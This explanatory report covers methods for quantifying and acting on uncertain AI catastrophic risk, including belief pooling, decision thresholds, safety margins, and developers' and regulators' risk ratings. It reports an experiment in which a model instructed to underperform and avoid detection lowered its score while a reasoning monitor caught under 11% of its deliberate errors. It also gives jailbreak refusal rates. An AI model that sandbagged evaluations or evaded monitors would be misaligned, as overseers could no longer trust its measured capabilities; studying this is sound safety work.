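The first expert is well informed and has nothing left to learn, so the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance. The second has hardly any evidence, three-quarters of it against a catastrophe, and can rule out almost nothing. A government might pay for research after hearing the second expert, but research would be useless if the first were right.

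The 250-fold gap could also come from disagreement about only the evidence against a catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.001, and a concerned person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has 0.25. Both see equally little evidence for a catastrophe (0.0005), but the sceptic sees far more against it (0.4995 compared with 0.0015). Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence on both sides. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

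### Where the method runs into trouble

Lohn's probability formula gives both experts 25% because it leaves out ignorance (I), which is a debatable choice. A common alternative splits I evenly between the two outcomes. That keeps the well-informed expert at 25% but moves the mostly ignorant one to almost 50%.

Combining experts' answers is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest of each answer is ignorance. The standard rules give a combined belief of 32%, because two independent sources have evidence for a catastrophe, and a plausibility of 100%, because neither has evidence against it.

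If both experts assign the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, they partly conflict. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on none, which leaves 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the remainder, so the belief and plausibility of a catastrophe are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

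Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same reports, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their corresponding numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. That gives about 17% here, so the same two opinions can produce a belief of 3%, 4%, 17% or 32%. Logarithmic pooling is usually the safer choice because AI experts share much of their evidence.

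Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts conflict strongly, a problem that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack and 1% certain that it will be an epidemic. Another is 99% certain of a loss of control and 1% certain of an epidemic. The rule discards everything they disagree on, which leaves an epidemic as 100% certain.

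Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Experts have less practice with degrees of belief than with probabilities, so their answers could be less accurate. His two extra questions are useful even without the arithmetic, because they show whether someone who says 25% has evidence or is guessing.

### Four ways to report the same risk

The loss-of-control preprint discussed earlier gives a single probability of 12.8%. Such a figure is easy to use and compare, but readers can't tell from the figure alone how much it depends on the author's choices.

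Adding a sensitivity analysis fixes much of this with little extra work. A critic who doubts that governments would limit computing power, for example, can see that the preprint's total rises to 21% without those limits. However, readers still have to judge how likely each assumption is.

Analysts can avoid that judgement by giving a lower and an upper probability that span every value they consider reasonable. The preprint's most and least favourable inputs give 4% and 30%. When experts disagree, analysts can keep the whole set of the experts' probabilities, called a credal set. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites work arguing that simply averaging these probabilities may overstate precision. However, one extreme opinion can make the range too wide to be useful, and the range leaves out errors in the model's structure.

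Paté-Cornell distinguishes six levels of detail, and the most detailed goes beyond the probability of a single event.

| Level | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | That the hazard exists |
| 1 | The worst possible case |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit |
| 3 | A best estimate |
| 4 | One risk curve |
| 5 | A family of risk curves |

A risk curve shows the yearly chance of exceeding each amount of damage. A family of curves has one curve for each set of assumptions. One might give a 1% chance of more than $10 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of more than $100 billion, while another gives 20% and 5% for the same amounts. The distance between curves represents lack of knowledge, separately from chance, which is represented by the shape of each curve.

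Some decisions don't need the higher levels. If a hazard is cheap to remove, knowing that it exists may be enough, and if the worst case is tolerable, nobody needs its probability. A family of curves is most useful for large, expensive decisions, but it requires many more judgements. The survey on computer worms came close to producing one, because its respondents gave probabilities for several amounts of damage. For extinction, a curve adds nothing to a single probability, since the amount of harm is fixed.

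### Does a decision need one number?

Bayesians object that a range only postpones the problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth buying if that chance is above

$10 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 2%

People who buy it act as if the probability were above 2%, and those who decline act as if it were lower. Bayesians conclude that people should state their probability openly and use it consistently, because their choices may otherwise contradict one another.

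Whether someone buys the safeguard shows only whether they put the probability of catastrophe above or below the break-even point of 2%. If the estimated range is 4% to 30%, the safeguard is worth buying at every value, so the decision doesn't need a single number. Analysts can help by publishing the break-even probability next to the range.

The two groups' final figures, 0.12% and 20%, fall on opposite sides of 2%, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard. For such cases, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result in the range. The worst expected loss is $200 billion without the safeguard and $110 billion with it, including its cost, so buying it is the better choice under this rule.

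In this example, the rule gives the same answer as adopting the 20% estimate, so the Bayesian objection still has some merit. The most pessimistic estimate in the set effectively determines the decision. The rule is harder to apply if the safeguard might also cause a catastrophe, because each option then has its own worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on AI could cause one.

They prefer policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Better software security is a plausible example, because it also prevents ordinary crime. Governments can adopt such policies without settling the dispute about probabilities. But a government that adopted only these policies would reject the $10 billion safeguard, and if the concerned group is right, it would give up an expected net benefit of $90 billion.

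## How do developers and regulators act on results this uncertain?

A rule that requires safeguards above a capability threshold can fail in two ways. The developer may miss a dangerous model and release it with too little protection, or may restrict a safe model. The second error can also do harm, because extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer networks, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.

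### A threshold under measurement error

Suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model whose true time horizon is above 24 hours. Testers measure a new model at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 24 hours. The threshold is at the top of that interval, so there is a 2.5% chance that the true value exceeds it.

If the errors are lognormal, the general formula is

P(true value > T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / m) / σ)

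Here T is the threshold, m is the median estimate, σ is the standard deviation of the error on a natural-log scale, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its mean. A 95% interval that runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate makes σ equal to ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.35.

Suppose the testers' elicitation probably understates the model's ability by a factor of 1.5, and this correction is itself uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. The median rises to 18 hours. The correction has a standard deviation of ln 1.5 / 1.96, or 0.21, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.35² + 0.21²), or 0.41. The threshold is now 0.7 standard deviations above the median, so the model has about a 24% chance of exceeding it.

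Most of that increase comes from the higher median. If the testers knew the factor was exactly 1.5, the chance would still be 21%. If they widened the interval but left the median at 12 hours, the chance would be less than 5%.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that the testers have no other information about the model. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If independent evidence pointed to a horizon of 10 hours, also uncertain by a factor of two, combining it with the test would give a median of about 13 hours and a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. A trend fitted to earlier models would not be independent evidence if poor elicitation had also lowered those models' scores.

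A factor of two is also optimistic. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval extending up to 66 hours. The upper half of that interval implies about a 21% chance that the horizon is above 24 hours, twice the estimate, before any allowance for elicitation.

### How large a safety margin?

If a developer requires safeguards only once the measured horizon reaches 24 hours, a model measured at just under 24 hours would need none, although on the assumptions above there is an 84% chance that its true horizon is over the threshold. To avoid acting too late, the developer needs a lower trigger, and the gap between that trigger and the 24-hour threshold is the safety margin.

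The right margin depends on the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of restricting a safe model, M the cost of missing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting it costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not restricting it costs p × M. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a needless restriction, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the trigger is

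24 hours / (1.5 × exp(1.645 × 0.41)) ≈ 8.2 hours

The trigger is about a third of the threshold because a factor of 1.5 corrects for weak elicitation and a factor of about 2 covers the remaining uncertainty. The model whose measured horizon is 12 hours would need safeguards even though its true horizon is probably below 24 hours.

The margin may also need to cover the time needed to build the safeguards. If building them takes 131 days, METR's middle estimate of the doubling time, the horizons of the newest models could double before the safeguards are ready. Allowing for that doubling would halve the trigger to about four hours.

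A wide margin means restricting many safe models. Of the models measured at exactly 8.2 hours, 95% would actually be below the threshold. More precise tests reduce the number of safe models restricted, and halving σ would raise the trigger from 8.2 to 11.4 hours.

### OpenAI's cyber decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has thresholds called High and Critical. The definition of Critical for cybersecurity contains no number. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

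On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI acted before it had concluded that the model was over the threshold, which gave it a safety margin, but it described that margin only in words. A finite number of tests can never completely rule out an ability, so developers could say they can't rule one out in almost any model. Without a probability, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have acted at a 5% chance that the model was over the threshold or only at 50%.

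On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that contamination may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeded at ten of 22 challenges that involved breaking into software similar to OpenAI's own systems, while Sol succeeded at one.

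The most direct evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra gained full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

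Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the top category, but this is weak evidence of inability because seven failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened".

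The scores and times are numerical, but OpenAI had to judge whether success against one browser and one operating system amounted to "many" critical systems. It chose the cautious answer, which is reasonable if underestimating the model would do far more harm than delaying it. It described the scores as lower bounds on ability and stated its conclusion as a belief, without giving a probability.

### Biological thresholds and the problem of refusals

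OpenAI also treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risk, meaning it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The decision drew on four tests, each with an indicative threshold. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
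|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. The tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. The one result below its threshold is also uncertain. Astra scored 45.4% on 108 questions, and if each question is treated as a single trial, the Wilson interval runs from 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold.

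The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI set the 54% figure at the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores, roughly the fourth-best. The 36.4% figure comes from only 12 people. A different group of scientists could have moved either threshold by several points.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level, which concerns help for experts in developing new threats. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on a test of predicting how well altered versions of a harmless virus assemble. The scores are precise, but they measure proxies for dangerous ability. OpenAI calls three of the four thresholds difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The "Not Critical" rating therefore depends largely on a judgement about where dangerous ability begins.

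Developers who conclude that a model is below a threshold also assume that it was trying to do well on the test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch secret underperformance reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but a drop of 16 points would bring the tacit-knowledge score of 90% below its threshold.

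Small tests also limit other negative findings. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High for AI self-improvement, partly because it solved only 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research. The 95% interval is 63% to 88%, so this test could not rule out that Astra met a threshold of, for example, 85%.

### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to rate alignment risk, the risk that a model will act harmfully against its developers' intentions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls this risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

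Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Errors that affect both models cancel out in this comparison, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations came to light. Such incidents should affect a rating even if they don't change the most likely level of risk, because a wider range of possible risks usually has a higher mean. A verbal scale makes it hard to tell how much of a change in rating comes from added uncertainty rather than greater danger.

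### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's code of practice asks for both risk modelling and risk estimation. Broadly, modelling maps the paths to a harm, while estimation assesses how likely and severe the harm is. Measure 3.3, on modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not say which methods qualify.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) states that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to reduce and disclose the risk if a threshold is crossed. The workshop paper by some of the same researchers describes the law as only recommending risk assessments, and adds that the EU and Californian rules both leave most of the method undefined.

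A developer's choice of method can decide the outcome. Suppose two developers each measure a model at 12 hours against a 24-hour threshold. One reports a 2.5% chance that the model exceeds the threshold, and the other, after allowing for elicitation, reports 24%. With no agreed method, a regulator would struggle to show that the first developer had done anything wrong. There is also no widely accepted rule for when a risk becomes intolerable, so two developers who both reported 24% could make opposite decisions.

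### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson, Raman and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the cyber thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. They found few numbers and many undefined terms, such as "meaningful" help. One exception was the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped this measure.

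They also object that many developers compare a new model with earlier models instead of with a world without AI. If each of five successive models raised the risk by 20%, none would look alarming compared with the one before it, but together they would raise the risk by about 150%.

One proposal is to break a risk threshold into measurable variables and connect them in a Bayesian network. Benchmarks, red-teaming, incident reports and expert judgement would supply the probabilities, and analysts would update them as new evidence arrived. The network could give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, so a developer could see whether a model was approaching the threshold as well as whether it had crossed it.

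They illustrate the idea with phishing. Their example network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, the same rate as for messages by human experts. Only 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. The researchers who ran the experiment also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms.

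Those figures show how the variables interact, although Jackson and colleagues do not calculate a final probability. If a filter stops 97.25% of the AI-written messages and 54% of the rest succeed, 1.5% succeed overall. If the filter stops only 90%, 5.4% succeed. That modest weakening of the filter multiplies the success rate by 3.6, almost as much as the 4.5-fold improvement from better messages. A threshold based only on the model's writing ability would not account for the filter's effect.

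Phishing is a relatively easy case, because attacks are common and security companies collect data on them. Jackson and colleagues accept that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, so their network would still depend on the judgements on which SaferAI's experts disagreed. They also say that society, not a statistical method, has to decide how much risk is intolerable. Anyone who set a limit on the network's output would still need a safety margin, because its probabilities would be uncertain.

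### Choosing the next test

Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which shows which inputs to a network matter most. But a developer deciding what to test next also needs to know which result could change the decision.

In the 12-hour example, the model gets safeguards because its chance of exceeding the threshold is 24% and the developer acts when that chance is above 5%. If the developer could add enough tasks to remove all the measurement error, there is a 44% chance that the measured horizon would be below 11.4 hours, low enough to lift the safeguards. A perfect study of elicitation would have only an 8% chance of lifting them, because it would have to show that the original test understated the model's ability by a factor of less than 1.12.

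The value of each test depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much money that change would save. If needless safeguards cost $100 million and a miss costs $1.9 billion, removing the measurement error is worth about $35 million on average, while the elicitation study is worth about $3 million. The elicitation study could still be the better purchase if it only requires running the same tasks with different software, because removing the measurement error requires long new tasks, which are expensive to create.

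Adding more questions to the virology test would probably not change Astra's High rating for biological risk, because Astra already scores far above the test's threshold. OpenAI says further laboratory studies of uplift might change the rating.

In cybersecurity, another perfect score would not change the Critical designation, so testing the safeguards is now more useful than more capability tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to stop such an attacker. If a test showed that these often fail too, that would be a reason to restrict access further.
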